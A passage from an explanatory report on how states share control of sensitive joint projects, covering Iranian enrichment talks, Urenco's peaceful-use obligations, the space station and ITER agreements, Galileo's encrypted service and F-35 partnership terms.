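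Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, publicly denounced the American proposal in early June. Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June, and the United States struck the enrichment sites nine days later. Nobody had yet settled who would own the plant or how the owners would vote. American and Israeli forces attacked Natanz and Fordow again in March 2026, according to taz.

By the autumn of 2026, the talks were about Iran's existing uranium and how much it could enrich by itself. In September, *Iran offers uranium compromise as part of plan to break US deadlock* (Harisi, 2026) reported that Iran had offered to dilute highly enriched uranium and transfer it to a third party. But Iran's security chief has repeated that the material will not leave the country, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*.

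In November the Saudi channel Al Arabiya, citing unnamed sources, reported that Washington would accept enrichment to 3.67 percent inside Iran (Weiss, 2026, *Trump reportedly agrees to allow uranium enrichment in Iran*). That would cross what the White House had called a red line in April. The reported terms include the return of IAEA inspectors and the release of frozen Iranian money, but no jointly owned plant. If the report is right, the proposal for a consortium has been dropped from the talks because the United States is prepared to concede national enrichment, which the joint plant was supposed to replace.

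### Does the promise cover tritium?

Urenco's plant in New Mexico raised a narrower question about military use. American warheads contain tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that increases their power. About 5.5 percent of it decays each year, so the government has to keep making more. The Energy Department pays the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned electricity company, to produce it in a commercial reactor. The company puts rods containing lithium into the core for about eighteen months, while the reactor continues to generate electricity for ordinary customers. The department then extracts the tritium from the rods.

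Under the Washington Agreement, uranium from the plant, and any "special nuclear material" made with it, "shall only be used for peaceful, non-explosive purposes". The agreement defines this material to include enriched uranium and plutonium but not tritium, so it is unclear whether Urenco's uranium may fuel the reactor that makes tritium.

*Peaceful Use Restrictions on Uranium Enriched at the Urenco Uranium Enrichment Facility* (Garvey 2012), by a lawyer at the Congressional Research Service, sets out two readings of the promise. On the narrow one, the promise still applies to the uranium in the reactor, but the only output it covers is special nuclear material. This would explain why the drafters mentioned that material separately. If the promise already covered every later use, the separate mention would be redundant, and courts try to avoid readings that make words redundant.

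On the broad reading, using uranium to make a warhead component is not a peaceful use, even if the reactor mainly produces electricity, because the word in the agreement is "only". This reading is hard to limit, because a reactor running on Urenco's fuel may also supply electricity to a military base through the grid, and nobody had objected to that.

Urenco took the narrow view. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Interagency Review Needed to Update U.S. Position on Enriched Uranium* (2014) that the company's managers raised the matter with the Joint Committee in July 2005. According to the company, the three governments placed no restriction on its contract with the Tennessee Valley Authority and did not distinguish between reactors that make tritium and those that do not.

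The American government interpreted its promise more strictly than the governments to which it had made it. The Energy Department used only "unobligated" uranium for tritium, meaning uranium with no foreign peaceful-use conditions. State Department officials told GAO that the United States demands similar promises when it exports nuclear material. If it read its own promise narrowly, its customers could do the same and use American fuel to make tritium for their weapons. The strict reading also strengthened the case for spending public money on an American enrichment plant, and GAO complained that the Energy Department had sometimes given Congress only vague reasons for it.

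The department applied the rule through bookkeeping. It could exchange a ton of obligated uranium for a ton of unobligated uranium in the records without moving either, so uranium that a foreign machine had enriched could in principle end up in the tritium reactor, as long as the department transferred the restriction to an equal quantity elsewhere.

The practice became expensive after the only company using American enrichment technology closed its last plant in May 2013. GAO recommended that the government review the practice, and the department neither agreed nor disagreed. According to World Nuclear News' *Future US enrichment needs require clarification*, the department has since found ways to stretch its unobligated stocks to 2038 or 2041, partly by diluting highly enriched uranium. Clearer drafting would have avoided the argument, as in an American agreement with Australia on laser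 enrichment, which covers by-products such as tritium and rules out "any military purpose".

### Urenco and British submarines

A larger test came on 29 June 2026, when Urenco announced that the British government had asked it to help restore a supply of reactor fuel "for defence purposes". Britain's nuclear submarines run on weapons-grade uranium, which Britain stopped making in 1962. It has since relied on the United States, which no longer produces any and may need its remaining stock.

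The International Panel on Fissile Materials argues in *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (2026) that the treaties probably allow this. The Treaty of Almelo bars the joint companies from making weapons-grade uranium for weapons, but not for submarine reactors. It also bars members from using centrifuges commercially outside the partnership, but a separate military plant would not be commercial. The panel expects Britain to build such a plant with centrifuges from the Enrichment Technology Company. The other governments could still block the supply through their influence over the company's shareholders, but this would be a corporate decision that the public might never see.

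The Dutch government told parliament that when the partners founded Urenco, Britain reserved the right to use the technology for national defence, and that the company was obliged to cooperate. The panel could not establish whether anyone wrote the reservation down at the time. Article IV of the treaty lets a member use information it receives from the others only for the collaboration, "except as may otherwise be agreed". An old understanding could count as such an agreement, but a written record would make it easier to rely on.

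Critics in both partner countries object. The Dutch anti-nuclear foundation Laka accuses its government of giving up the strict separation of civil and military uses, junge Welt reports. In Germany, Mareike Hermeier, a member of parliament for the Left party, argues that the unanimity rule gives Berlin a veto. The panel disagrees because it finds no explicit power in the treaty to deny a member centrifuges. The German government says Britain does not plan to use uranium enriched in Germany. According to taz, the government has not said whether Urenco's researchers in Gronau will contribute their knowledge.

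Germany may soon find it harder to stay out of the matter. Its government is prepared to pay about €4 billion for the third of Urenco that RWE and E.ON own, according to Nieuws.nl's *Duitsland wil belang in uraniumverrijker Urenco kopen* (2026). Realtid's *Tysklands energiplan*, citing German government sources, says that Britain asked for the purchase to keep the company in European hands after American buyers showed interest in a stake. The purchase would make the German government a direct owner, like the British and Dutch governments, of a company that one partner wants to use for its navy.

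## The space station and ITER, from the 1980s: access in proportion to contribution

Urenco's members are arguing about a military use that their treaty never clearly settled. The countries that built the International Space Station had a similar argument while negotiating their main agreement, and they ended it by letting each partner judge how others use the parts it supplies. Each partner contributes laboratories, robotic arms or transport, keeps ownership of its hardware, and gets a share of the station's use in return. ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France, also receives most of its contributions as hardware, but its members wanted to learn how to build the reactor as well as use it.

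### Owning the parts

President Reagan invited America's allies to join a space station in January 1984. Logsdon describes the American space programme in this period as a tool of foreign policy, meant to show that the United States was an open society that shared its achievements. Europe and Canada had reasons to be wary. *Together in Orbit* (Logsdon, 1998) recounts that in the 1970s NASA had dropped the idea of developing parts of the Space Shuttle jointly with Europe. NASA judged European industry to be five to ten years behind, thought the United States might lose more than it gained, and did not want the Shuttle to depend on foreign suppliers for critical items.

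A station made of separate modules reduced both worries. The partners began work under initial agreements and signed a full agreement in 1988. They invited Russia to join in 1993 and signed a replacement agreement on 29 January 1998. The Government of Canada's *Civil International Space Station Agreement Implementation Act* (1999) reprints the 1998 text. Fifteen governments signed the 1998 agreement, but the eleven European ones count as a single partner and act through the European Space Agency (ESA).

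Each partner owns the parts it provides, even if another country builds them. The first module, Zarya, belongs to the United States, which paid for it, although a Russian company built it and a Russian rocket launched it. Each partner also registers its parts as its own space objects and keeps legal control over them. If an American invents something in Europe's laboratory, patent law treats the invention as made in Europe.

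The space station partners are required to share only the technical data that both sides consider necessary, and they don't have to share anything their own export laws forbid. They normally share data on how the modules fit together freely, but the supplier can restrict the use of detailed designs. Europe could therefore attach a laboratory to an American module without learning how to build the module, much as the operators of an American plant can run Urenco's centrifuges without seeing inside them.

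### Half a laboratory and a twelfth of the crew

Intelsat measured how much each member used and charged it accordingly. The station's partners worked in the other direction, from what each one supplied to what it could use. Under NASA and ESA's *MoU on Space Station Cooperation* (1998), a partner that provides a laboratory keeps the use of it, except for a part that goes to the partners that supply power, cooling and other services. Russia stands outside this exchange. It keeps all of its own laboratories and most of its own power, and the other four partners divide the rest, as NASA and ESA set out:

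| Partner | Space in Europe's Columbus laboratory | Space in Japan's laboratory | Space in NASA's laboratories | Power and crew time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 46.7% | 46.7% | 97.7% | 76.6% |
| Japan | none | 51% | none | 12.8% |
| Europe | 51% | none | none | 8.3% |
| Canada | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |

Columbus has room for ten racks of experiments. Europe built it but controls only about five of them. NASA gets nearly as many because its solar panels and cooling system keep the laboratory running, and Canada, which has no laboratory, gets a quarter of a rack for its robotic arms. (The memorandum states Canada's share as the equivalent of 2.3 percent of all the space that the other three provide.)

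A rack is of little use without power and crew time, and Europe's share of both is much smaller. Of every 40 hours the crew on the non-Russian side have for research, NASA gets about 31 and Europe gets 3 hours and 20 minutes. Europe can use its hours and electricity in any laboratory, and it can buy or barter for more, but its half of Columbus is a poor guide to how much research it can do there.

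According to ASK Magazine (2013), NASA's management journal, the partners considered selecting experiments by peer review, as at CERN, but decided to let each partner choose its own. A weak European experiment can therefore take a place that a better Japanese one could have used, but no government has to explain to its parliament why foreign scientists filled the laboratory it paid for.

A coordination board makes operational decisions by consensus. If its members cannot agree in time, the NASA chair decides. This power is similar to Comsat's majority in the early years of Intelsat, but weaker. A partner that objects can delay applying the decision to its own modules while the governments consult, political questions go straight to consultation, and the board cannot change any partner's share.

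### Paying in kind

Under the agreement, the partners are to keep exchanges of money to a minimum. They mostly contribute in kind, with components or services instead of cash. NASA launched Columbus on the Shuttle, and in return ESA had European industry build two connecting modules that now belong to NASA. ESA later covered its share of the station's common running costs by flying five cargo ships, and then by supplying a propulsion module for NASA's Orion spacecraft. In a 1997 memorandum, NASA and ESA agreed that European researchers would have opportunities to use the station before Columbus arrived.

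Governments like barter because the money stays at home. A European minister can more easily defend a contract for a factory in Turin than a transfer to Houston. Contributors also gain skills they would not get by paying cash. European firms, for example, learned to build spacecraft that dock automatically. The drawback is that there is no market rate for trading cargo ships for crew time, so the agencies have to negotiate each exchange separately.

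The arrangement made the partners depend on one another, which the United States had first tried to avoid. Guidance for American negotiators, now at the Reagan Library, called for a core station that the United States could run with no outside help except Canada's servicing system. This explains why Canada, the smallest contributor, is the only partner that the agreement bars from taking away something the others need when it withdraws. Any member state can leave with a year's notice, but if Canada leaves, it must ensure that the United States can go on using the Canadian arms, and supply the drawings and spare parts, in return for compensation.

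No such clause binds Russia, whose contribution matters more. Russia's main module and cargo ships can control the station's position and raise it when it sinks towards the atmosphere. When the partners invited Russia in 1993, Washington wanted to save money and to keep Russian rocket engineers from selling their skills elsewhere, and it accepted depending on Russia in return.

### The Pentagon's claim

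The Defense Department did not want a space station at first. An early official statement, in a documentary history hosted by The Black Vault, said the department had found no need for a crewed one, although national security users could pay to use it like anybody else. American officials played down the possibility of military use abroad. Physics Today reported in 1987 that the negotiators had "carefully finessed" the issue. NASA officials told the partners that the Pentagon was a potential user, while the agreements promised that the station would be used only for peaceful purposes.

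That ambiguity ended in December 1986, when the Pentagon decided it might use the station for research on "Star Wars", Reagan's missile defence plan. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. May Use Space Station for ‘Star Wars’* called this a reversal of policy that could upset the partners. In February the State Department assured them that the station was for peaceful purposes. But a source quoted in the newspaper's *Platform Will Be Used Peacefully, U.S. Promises Its Partners in Space* said the United States wanted to preserve its options on its own modules.

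The talks then stalled. An ESA official told Marsh, in *U.S., Europe Still Far Apart After Talks on Space Station*, that "there was no evolution in the U.S. position." In April 1987 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger wrote to the secretary of state that the United States should be ready to "go forward alone if the price of cooperation is too high", according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987). By "price" he meant a ban on military activities or an equal say for the partners. Europe, Japan and Canada were planning to spend a combined $3.8 billion, and the press then put the station's cost at $8 billion, so going alone would have been expensive but possible.

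Weinberger may have wanted a station for the United States alone. In Smithsonian Magazine's *How Cold War Politics Shaped International Space Station*, Logsdon says that this was why the department halted the negotiations and "tried to torpedo them". If that was the aim, the department failed, but it got much of what it had asked for on military use.

The 1998 agreement describes the station as civil and dedicates it to peaceful purposes, but does not define them. Under Article 9, the partner that provides a module decides whether a proposed use of it is peaceful. If the US Air Force wanted to test a sensor in Columbus, Europe's laboratory, Europe could refuse, even if the test used one of NASA's racks there, whereas only the United States would decide on a test in an American laboratory. A partner cannot use the rule to stop another from using the station's shared power or services.

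The partners could sign this clause because it didn't require them to agree on what "peaceful" meant. Japan had long taken the word to mean non-military. The United States took it to mean non-aggressive, and the version of its *National Space Policy* published by SpaceNews states that peaceful purposes allow activities "in pursuit of national security". Each government could apply its own reading to its own modules, so the clause mainly limits what others may do in a partner's laboratory.

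The station's publicly known military uses are modest. The Pentagon's Space Test Program has sent up experiments, mostly sensors, electronics and material samples. The most revealing was a US Naval Research Laboratory camera that began photographing coastal waters in 2009. It was attached to Japan's laboratory, so Japan decided whether its use was peaceful. The camera was easy to approve because it served both the navy and civilian oceanographers. Public records show no weapons test on the station, but a secret test would probably not appear in them.

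### China outside, Russia inside

A new partner needs every existing partner's consent, because the station agreement can be amended only by written agreement of all the governments. Outsiders need the same consent to use a laboratory. The United States has never been willing to admit China. Since 2011 an American law has barred NASA from working directly with Chinese state bodies unless Congress approves or the FBI certifies that the contact carries no security risk. China completed its own station, Tiangong, in 2022. It had planned one since 1992, so exclusion did not create the Chinese programme, but it removed any chance that China would depend on its rivals for access to a space station.

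Russia remained a partner in the space station after it invaded Ukraine, although the invasion ended its cooperation with CERN. ESA stopped working with Russia on a Mars rover within weeks. But neither Russia nor the United States could easily run the station without the other. Russia never launched its planned power platform, which NASA and ESA listed at 19 kilowatts, so its modules draw power from the American solar panels. The Americans relied on Russian engines to keep the station in orbit. In July 2022 the head of Russia's space agency announced that his country would leave after 2024. That same month NASA and the Russian agency agreed to carry each other's crew members without payment, and Russia later committed to staying until 2028.

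The peaceful-purposes clause had little to do with it. When three cosmonauts posed on board in July 2022 with the flags of Russian-backed separatists in Ukraine, NASA's only response was a rebuke that referred to the station's peaceful purpose. The agreement has no procedure for expelling a partner, and even if it had one, the other partners would still have needed Russia's engines.

### ITER's elevenths

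ITER's engineers plan to fuse two forms of hydrogen, deuterium and tritium, in a magnetic chamber at about 150 million degrees. They aim to get ten times as much power out of the fuel as they put in to heat it, though the machine will not generate electricity. The European Union (through Euratom), China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States signed the ITER agreement in Paris on 21 November 2006. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006) includes the agreement's text.

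Separate documents divide the construction cost into eleven equal shares. Europe, which won the site, pays five (about 45 percent), and the other six members pay one each (about 9 percent). Members were to provide about nine-tenths of the total as components rather than cash. Each member has a domestic agency that orders its parts, usually from its own industry, and ships them to France.

ITER's members split the work on important types of part among themselves, because each expected to need the skills for its own fusion power stations later. A single buyer would have given each type to the best supplier. Europe and Japan both make the largest magnets, and six of the seven members supplied superconducting cable for them. Europe and Korea share the nine sectors of the vacuum vessel, the steel chamber that holds the hot gas.

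At ITER, a member's contribution affects its voting power but not its access to knowledge. The members must agree unanimously on the biggest decisions, including the total budget and each member's share. They try to settle most others by consensus, and if that fails they hold a vote weighted by contribution. But under the agreement, the members must share the scientific and technological benefits of fusion research equally, so a member that pays one eleventh of the cost may use all of the results for research. The space station's partners cannot share astronaut time in this way, because each hour can go to only one partner, while all seven ITER members can use the same magnet design.

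The ITER treaty also deals more directly than the space station agreement with hold-up, in which a member threatens to leave in order to win better terms. Europe, as host, cannot withdraw. The other members could not give notice to leave for the first ten years, and any member that leaves still owes its share of the construction costs.

### Who may use an invention

Like CERN, ITER must publish its scientific results, but it first allows time to apply for patents. An annex to its agreement sets separate rules, as Intelsat did, for intellectual property created in the project and intellectual property created outside it. If a Japanese firm invents a way of welding magnets while working for ITER, for example, it can own the patent, but Japan must ensure that the other members get a free and irrevocable licence to use the method in publicly funded fusion research. A Korean company that wants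 to use the method in a commercial reactor must also be able to get a licence, but the firm can charge for it, on terms no worse than those it offers other customers. The annex encourages licensing for uses outside fusion, such as shipbuilding, but does not require it.

If the firm patented the method before it joined, and ITER needs it, the firm keeps the patent, but members still get the free research licence. Trade secrets have more protection. ITER receives them to build and repair its own machine, and must keep them confidential. A laboratory in another member country has to buy a licence or the finished part, and the supplier need only make its "best efforts" to provide one or the other.

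Under these rules, whoever makes a part still has an advantage, because a patent on a welding method does not describe the failed attempts or train the welders. The drafters could not compel a firm to pass on that experience, so governments insisted on making difficult parts themselves. Licences continue after a member leaves, so a withdrawing country keeps the results it helped to pay for.

Article 20 restricts military use more than the station's clause does. The members, as well as the organisation, must use everything they receive or produce under the agreement "solely for peaceful purposes", and they may not pass it to anyone else for use in nuclear weapons. They remain free to use whatever they develop independently. The Council is to adopt a non-proliferation policy and the members are to consult about problems, but the article does not provide for inspectors. National export laws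 override any duty to share.

ITER is less likely to aid weapons programmes than a shared enrichment plant, because fusion does not need uranium or plutonium. But ITER will burn tritium, which warheads also use, and the participating countries include China, Russia, the United States, India and France, which all have nuclear weapons. The distinction between knowledge from ITER and knowledge developed independently will be hard to enforce when the same national laboratories work on both.

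### What the bargain cost

In 2006 ITER's members expected to start the reactor in 2016. By 2010 the date had moved to late 2019, and in 2016 it moved to 2025. In 2024 the director-general, Pietro Barabaschi, proposed a new schedule in which research would begin in 2034, the magnets would reach full strength in 2036 and tritium experiments would start in 2039. The new schedule would add about €5 billion to the cost. The headline delay of nine years, from 2025 to 2034, is somewhat misleading, because the test planned for 2025 was a brief one in an incomplete machine. Tritium experiments slipped by four years, from 2035 to 2039. The reactor was still being assembled in 2026.

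In-kind supply caused part of this. Each component counts towards a member's share at a fixed value, whatever it costs to make. If a coil is credited at 100 and the factory spends 160, the member pays the difference. If the designers in France then change the coil and add another 20 to the cost, the member has no reason to pay for somebody else's change. The designers have no authority over the factory, so work can stop while the two sides argue. Moving the job elsewhere is hard because the agreement requires the Council to get the consent of the members concerned.

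The ITER agreement requires an outside assessment of the management every two years. The 2013 assessment found slow decisions and poor coordination between the central team and the domestic agencies, and it recommended bringing in a new director-general sooner. Bernard Bigot took over in 2015, with a reserve fund to pay for design changes and a board that included the agency heads in joint decisions. These changes gave the central team some of the control it would have had from the start if members had paid in cash.

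ITER still had trouble fitting its parts together. Engineers found that the edges of vacuum vessel sectors from Korea did not meet the specified dimensions, and that corrosion had cracked cooling pipes on the thermal shields. In 2023 they lifted out an installed sector, and they did not lower a repaired one into place until April 2025. Splitting work between factories on different continents makes mismatches more likely, but a single supplier can also weld badly. The COVID-19 pandemic and questions from the French nuclear regulator added delays unrelated to how members paid.

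ITER's exact cost is unknown because the members spend most of the money at home under different accounting rules. In 2018 the US Energy Department put the total at about $65 billion, roughly three times ITER's own figure, and ITER disputed the estimate. The Government Accountability Office had reported in 2014 that the estimated cost of the American contribution had risen by almost $3 billion, to about $4 billion. Each member can see its own spending but cannot check whether its partners are getting their parts made more cheaply.

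In-kind supply has also made it harder to push a member out. Russia remained in ITER after 2022, and a large magnet coil left St Petersburg for France in November of that year. If the other members had refused the coil, they would have had to make another.

### Competitors at home

ITER's members designed it as the step before national power stations, and the long delay has tempted some of them to start the next step early. China is building a smaller reactor, BEST, in Hefei, and as of 2025 planned to finish it in 2027. In the United States, the private company Commonwealth Fusion Systems was aiming for the same year with its machine, SPARC, which uses a newer type of magnet. Private fusion companies had raised almost $10 billion worldwide by mid-2025. Britain, which had taken part in ITER through Euratom, decided in 2023 to spend the money on fusion at home instead of rejoining the European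 programme.

These projects compete with ITER for engineers and public money, and one of them may produce more fusion power than it consumes before ITER burns any tritium. They also benefit from ITER, because manufacturers learned to make superconductors and large vacuum vessels in quantity by filling its orders, and in 2023 its Council asked the organisation to share more of its knowledge with private companies. Neither BEST nor SPARC had been shown to work when their developers announced those dates, and fusion projects often run late, so ITER may still be the first to sustain fusion on the scale of a power station.

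The competition arises partly because the bargain is working as intended. Members accepted a slower and more expensive project so that each could learn to make the difficult parts. As they learn, they have less need to wait for the shared machine. A partner on the space station has no equivalent alternative, because it receives time on a station that it cannot copy.

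## Galileo and joint fighter aircraft, from the 1990s: who controls the military functions

The partners in Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system, and in the F-35, an American-led fighter programme, have argued for two decades about who may use the military functions and who can cut them off. Any number of receivers can pick up a satellite navigation signal without weakening it, so a government that wants to keep others off the signal has to encrypt it and control the keys. Governments can also restrict the use of modern fighters, because an air force that owns an aircraft may still need another government's software and data to use it in combat.

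### How a civil system got an encrypted signal

In the 1990s Europeans relied on GPS, which the US military runs. Until May 2000 it deliberately made the civil signal less accurate, and in a war it could deny the signal to a whole region. The European Commission proposed a separate system under civil control in 1999, and the member governments agreed in March 2002 to pay for its development. Galileo belongs to the European Union, but the EU's own space agency has very little technical expertise and relies on ESA to carry out the work, as Parsonson explains in *What does “exclusively peaceful” really mean?*

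Anyone can use Galileo's open signal for free. The Public Regulated Service is an encrypted signal, harder to jam or imitate, for users that governments approve. Its planners talked mostly about police, customs and emergency services, which would still need to navigate if someone jammed the open signal in a crisis. Armed forces need such a signal for the same reason.

The member states disagreed about whether to acknowledge that Galileo had military uses. Britain, whose forces used the military GPS signal, insisted that Galileo was a civil system, while France was more open to military use. They left the matter to each government. A 2011 EU decision gives every member state unlimited access to the encrypted service and lets each one choose its own users, so a defence ministry needs permission only from its own government. As on the space station, the members did not have to agree on a common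 definition of permitted use.

If an enemy is exploiting Galileo, the EU's member governments must decide unanimously what to do, although the EU's foreign policy chief can give provisional orders when there is no time to meet. The American president can make the same decision about GPS without anyone else's agreement.

### The dispute with Washington over frequencies

In December 2001 Paul Wolfowitz, the American deputy defense secretary, wrote to European defense ministers to object to Galileo's signals. The United States was adding a new military signal, the M-code, to GPS. In a war it planned to jam the civil signals around the battlefield so that the enemy could not navigate, while its own forces kept using the M-code. But the Europeans were considering signals that overlapped with the M-code, and the United States could not have jammed those without jamming the M-code too.

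In 2003 the EU agreed to move its encrypted signal, and early in 2004 it agreed to move its open one. The EU and the United States signed an agreement on 26 June 2004. Under the agreement, Galileo's open signal and a future civil GPS signal would have a common design, so a cheap receiver could use both. The United States kept the ability to deny Galileo's open service to an enemy, which had been its main concern. It then stopped opposing the project.

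Europe was in a better position with Galileo than France and West Germany had been with Symphonie, because it now had its own rocket. It lost that independence for a time in 2024, when the EU launched four Galileo satellites on American Falcon 9s because Ariane 5 had retired and Russian rockets were no longer available.

### What China gained

China joined Galileo in October 2003 and promised €200 million. The EU wanted the money and access to a large market. China wanted technology and a navigation system that the United States could not switch off. The agreement excluded China from the encrypted service from the start.

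China's influence over Galileo then shrank. It had joined the body that managed the programme's development, but the EU dissolved that body at the end of 2006 and transferred its work to an EU agency with no seats for outside states. When private investors then failed to provide their share of the funding, the EU took over the whole cost and kept the sensitive contracts for European firms. China lost its place in the project, but it lost little money because it had spent only part of what it promised, mostly on work by Chinese companies.

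China already had its own system, BeiDou, whose first satellites went up in 2000. In April 2007 it launched the first of a new type meant for global coverage. The new satellite's signals overlapped with Galileo's encrypted signal, so European officials had the same complaint about BeiDou that Wolfowitz had made about Galileo.

The most specific evidence that BeiDou benefited from the partnership is China's purchase of atomic clocks. A receiver works out its distance from a satellite by timing the signal, so a timing error of a billionth of a second makes the distance wrong by 30 centimetres. Reuters reported in 2013 that China had bought rubidium clocks from the Swiss firm that supplied Galileo and had used them on early satellites of the new type. China might have made this ordinary commercial purchase without joining the partnership, though the partnership probably made the sale easier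 to approve. Chinese engineers also worked with Europeans on receivers and applications, but nobody has published a good measure of what they learned.

BeiDou, China's satellite navigation system, reached global coverage in 2020. Taking part in Galileo may have saved China some years of development, but it cannot be why China has its own system, because China had started one before joining.

### Britain on the outside

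Britain had helped pay for Galileo, and a British company, Surrey Satellite Technology, had built the navigation payloads for the first 34 operational satellites. In 2018 the European Commission told the British government that British firms could no longer work on the secure parts of the system after Brexit. The EU also moved a back-up security centre from Britain to Spain.

Britain and the EU disagreed about what kind of access Britain should have. EU rules allow an outside country to use the encrypted signal if it signs agreements on security and access, and the EU was prepared to negotiate one. Britain would then have had working receivers but no part in designing their security. The British government replied that its forces could not depend on a signal whose security British engineers could not examine. The EU would not reveal the system's weaknesses to a country outside its laws and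 courts, and its officials often pointed out that Britain had supported the strict rules on outsiders when it was a member.

In November 2018 Theresa May, the prime minister, announced that British forces would not use Galileo. Britain got no refund of its contributions to the system. Her government had set aside £92 million to study a British alternative, which it expected to cost £3 billion to £5 billion. Her successor's government cancelled the project in September 2020. The threat to build alone had little influence on the EU, which already had a working system and did not need British money to finish it.

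Britain remains in ESA, which is separate from the EU, as Laurent Jaffart, an ESA director, told a committee of the UK Parliament. It therefore belongs to the agency that develops Galileo's satellites but has no right to their encrypted signal.

### The European Space Agency turns to defence

Josef Aschbacher, ESA's director general, cited Galileo's encrypted service when he asked for a larger role in defence. In *ESA Director General address, Brussels 28 October*, he listed it among the "security-ready systems" that ESA had already helped to create. He wanted governments to fund European Resilience from Space, a programme that would combine observation satellites, navigation and secure communications for military and civilian users.

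The *Convention for the establishment of a European Space Agency* (1975) commits ESA to cooperation "for exclusively peaceful purposes". For decades ESA disavowed any part in defence, according to Breaking Defense's *In historic shift, ESA poised to take on defense role* (2025), although it worked on EU systems with obvious military uses. Ministers meeting in Bremen in November 2025 approved the new programme as part of a record budget of €22.3 billion over three years. ESA (2025) announced a "clear mandate" to use space for "non-aggressive defence purposes".

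The members left the convention unchanged and took "peaceful" to mean non-aggressive, as the United States had for the space station. Aschbacher told Posaner (2025), in *European Space Agency launches into defence with military satellite plan*, that members had discussed this at length in 2024, and that the best proof that they agreed was their request for a programme. Jean-Pol Poncelet, a former Belgian defence minister, had already said in 2002 that the phrase "basically comes down to 'non-aggressive'", according to Finabel (2024), a centre for cooperation between European armies.

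Lawyers generally accept that the way states apply a treaty over time helps to settle its meaning, so ESA's broad reading of "peaceful purposes" is probably defensible. Persoz (2023) makes the best objection, in an article on the UN's space treaties. The UN Charter already forbids aggression everywhere, so the phrase would add nothing if it forbade only aggression. ESA's convention also says "exclusively", which is hard to explain on the broad reading. CERN's explicit ban on military work would be harder to reinterpret.

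ESA's voting rules made the change easier. The programme is optional, which means that a majority of members can approve it, and any member that declares itself not interested pays nothing and loses its vote on how the programme runs. A neutral country such as Austria could therefore stay out of defence work but could not block it.

ESA does not intend to operate military satellites itself. It will help design an EU observation service, planned to start in 2028, combining EU-owned satellites with spare capacity on national ones. Aschbacher promised that each state would keep full control of its own systems. In September 2026, ESA hired the companies ICEYE and Leonardo to lead rival studies of how the service should work, including its governance (ESA, 2026). The governments have therefore approved the money before settling who will decide where to point the satellites.

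The sums are still small. Breaking Defense's *ESA leaders greenlight $1.6 billion for new ‘non-aggressive’ space security initiative* (2025) reports that €1.35 billion was approved, while the technology site Fudzilla reports that members pledged about €1.2 billion of the €1.35 billion requested, or some 5 percent of ESA's budget. Members had another year to pledge more. Parsonson worries that defence will take money from exploration, for which ESA requested €3.7 billion and received just over €2.9 billion. Exploration still received €200 million more than in the previous three years, though the increase did not cover inflation, and it is not clear that the money it was denied went to defence.

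### Buying into the F-35

The United States led the F-35 project from the beginning. It wanted the aircraft for its air force, navy and marines, paid most of the development cost, and offered allies three levels of partnership.

| Level | Partners | Intended share of development cost | Actual payment | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Britain | About 10% | About $2 billion | Helped to set the requirements and choose the contractor |
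| II | Italy, the Netherlands | About 5% each | About $1 billion and $800 million | Some staff in the programme office, limited say on requirements |
| III | Turkey, Canada, Australia, Norway, Denmark | 1 to 2% each | About $110 million to $175 million each | Information and a small presence in the office |

All eight partners could buy the aircraft without the usual surcharge for development and receive part of the fees when other countries bought it. Their firms could compete for contracts, but no partner was guaranteed a workshare, which is a set part of the design and production for its industry. Lockheed Martin, the main contractor, was supposed to pick suppliers on value. This kept costs down, but a government could pay to join the programme and see its companies win very little. From 2006 the partners signed a further agreement tying their payments for production and upgrades to the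 number of aircraft each planned to buy, so the original levels of participation mattered less.

Britain had paid the most, but it still could not get the access it wanted to the aircraft's software, which would let it repair the programs and add British weapons without asking Washington. In March 2006 the procurement minister, Paul Drayson, told a US Senate committee that Britain could not buy the aircraft without the technology it needed. Two months later George W. Bush and Tony Blair announced that Britain would have "operational sovereignty" over its F-35s, and Britain signed the new agreement in December. Britain later made a similar demand over Galileo, but Washington had wanted Britain's order and good will, while the EU in 2018 had less to lose by refusing.

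Britain did not get the source code, the form of the software that programmers can read and change. An American official confirmed in 2009 that no partner would get it. British, Australian and Canadian staff instead work in a laboratory at an American air base in Florida, where they prepare mission data files, which the aircraft's computers use to recognise enemy radars and missiles. Israel never became a full partner but negotiated the right to install some of its own electronics, so a country's contribution to development costs was evidently a poor guide to how much control it would have.

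### Turkey's removal

Turkey planned to buy 100 F-35s, and its firms made more than 900 of the parts, including sections of the fuselage. It also ordered the S-400, a Russian air defence system. American officials feared that if the system's radar operated near F-35s every day, it would collect data that could help Russia detect the aircraft. The first S-400 components arrived on 12 July 2019, and five days later the United States announced that it was removing Turkey from the F-35 programme.

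Turkey had already taken formal ownership of its first aircraft, and its pilots were training on them, but the aircraft had never left the United States. The US Air Force later bought eight that Lockheed Martin had built for Turkey. Turkey said it had paid about $1.4 billion.

Turkey made 900 parts for the fighter, but this did not protect its place in the program the way Russia's engines protected its place in the space station. The United States could replace the Turkish suppliers because it had the designs and other firms could learn to make the parts. The Pentagon expected to spend $500 million to $600 million on moving the work. The move took longer than planned, and some Turkish companies were still delivering parts in 2022. Turkey's own fighter, the Kaan, first flew in February 2024, with American engines.

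### The argument over updates

In March 2025 the United States briefly stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine and, according to press reports, also stopped updating the jammers on Ukraine's F-16s. European politicians asked whether Washington could also stop updating their F-35s, and some suspected that the aircraft had a hidden "kill switch". The Pentagon and the Belgian and Swiss authorities denied that one existed.

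The United States could limit another country's use of the F-35 without a kill switch, by withholding support. The aircraft would still fly, but its mission data would go out of date, making it worse at recognising new threats. It would also soon lack spare parts, which users draw from a shared pool that the United States manages. Losing this support would matter little in the first days of a war, but over weeks and months it would make a long campaign without American approval very difficult.

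Canada ordered a review of its planned F-35 purchase that March, and Portugal's defence minister expressed doubts about buying the aircraft. Spain ruled it out in August. Other countries kept buying, including Denmark, which ordered 16 more in October 2025 even though it was in a dispute with Donald Trump over Greenland. Denmark already had the bases, trained crews and a fleet of F-35s, and no European manufacturer could offer an equivalent.

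### Two companies and one cockpit

France and Germany planned to have an alternative by about 2040. Their Future Combat Air System, or FCAS, would combine a new fighter with drones and a "combat cloud", a network linking them. In 2018, Airbus and the French manufacturer Dassault agreed to work on it, and Spain joined a year later.

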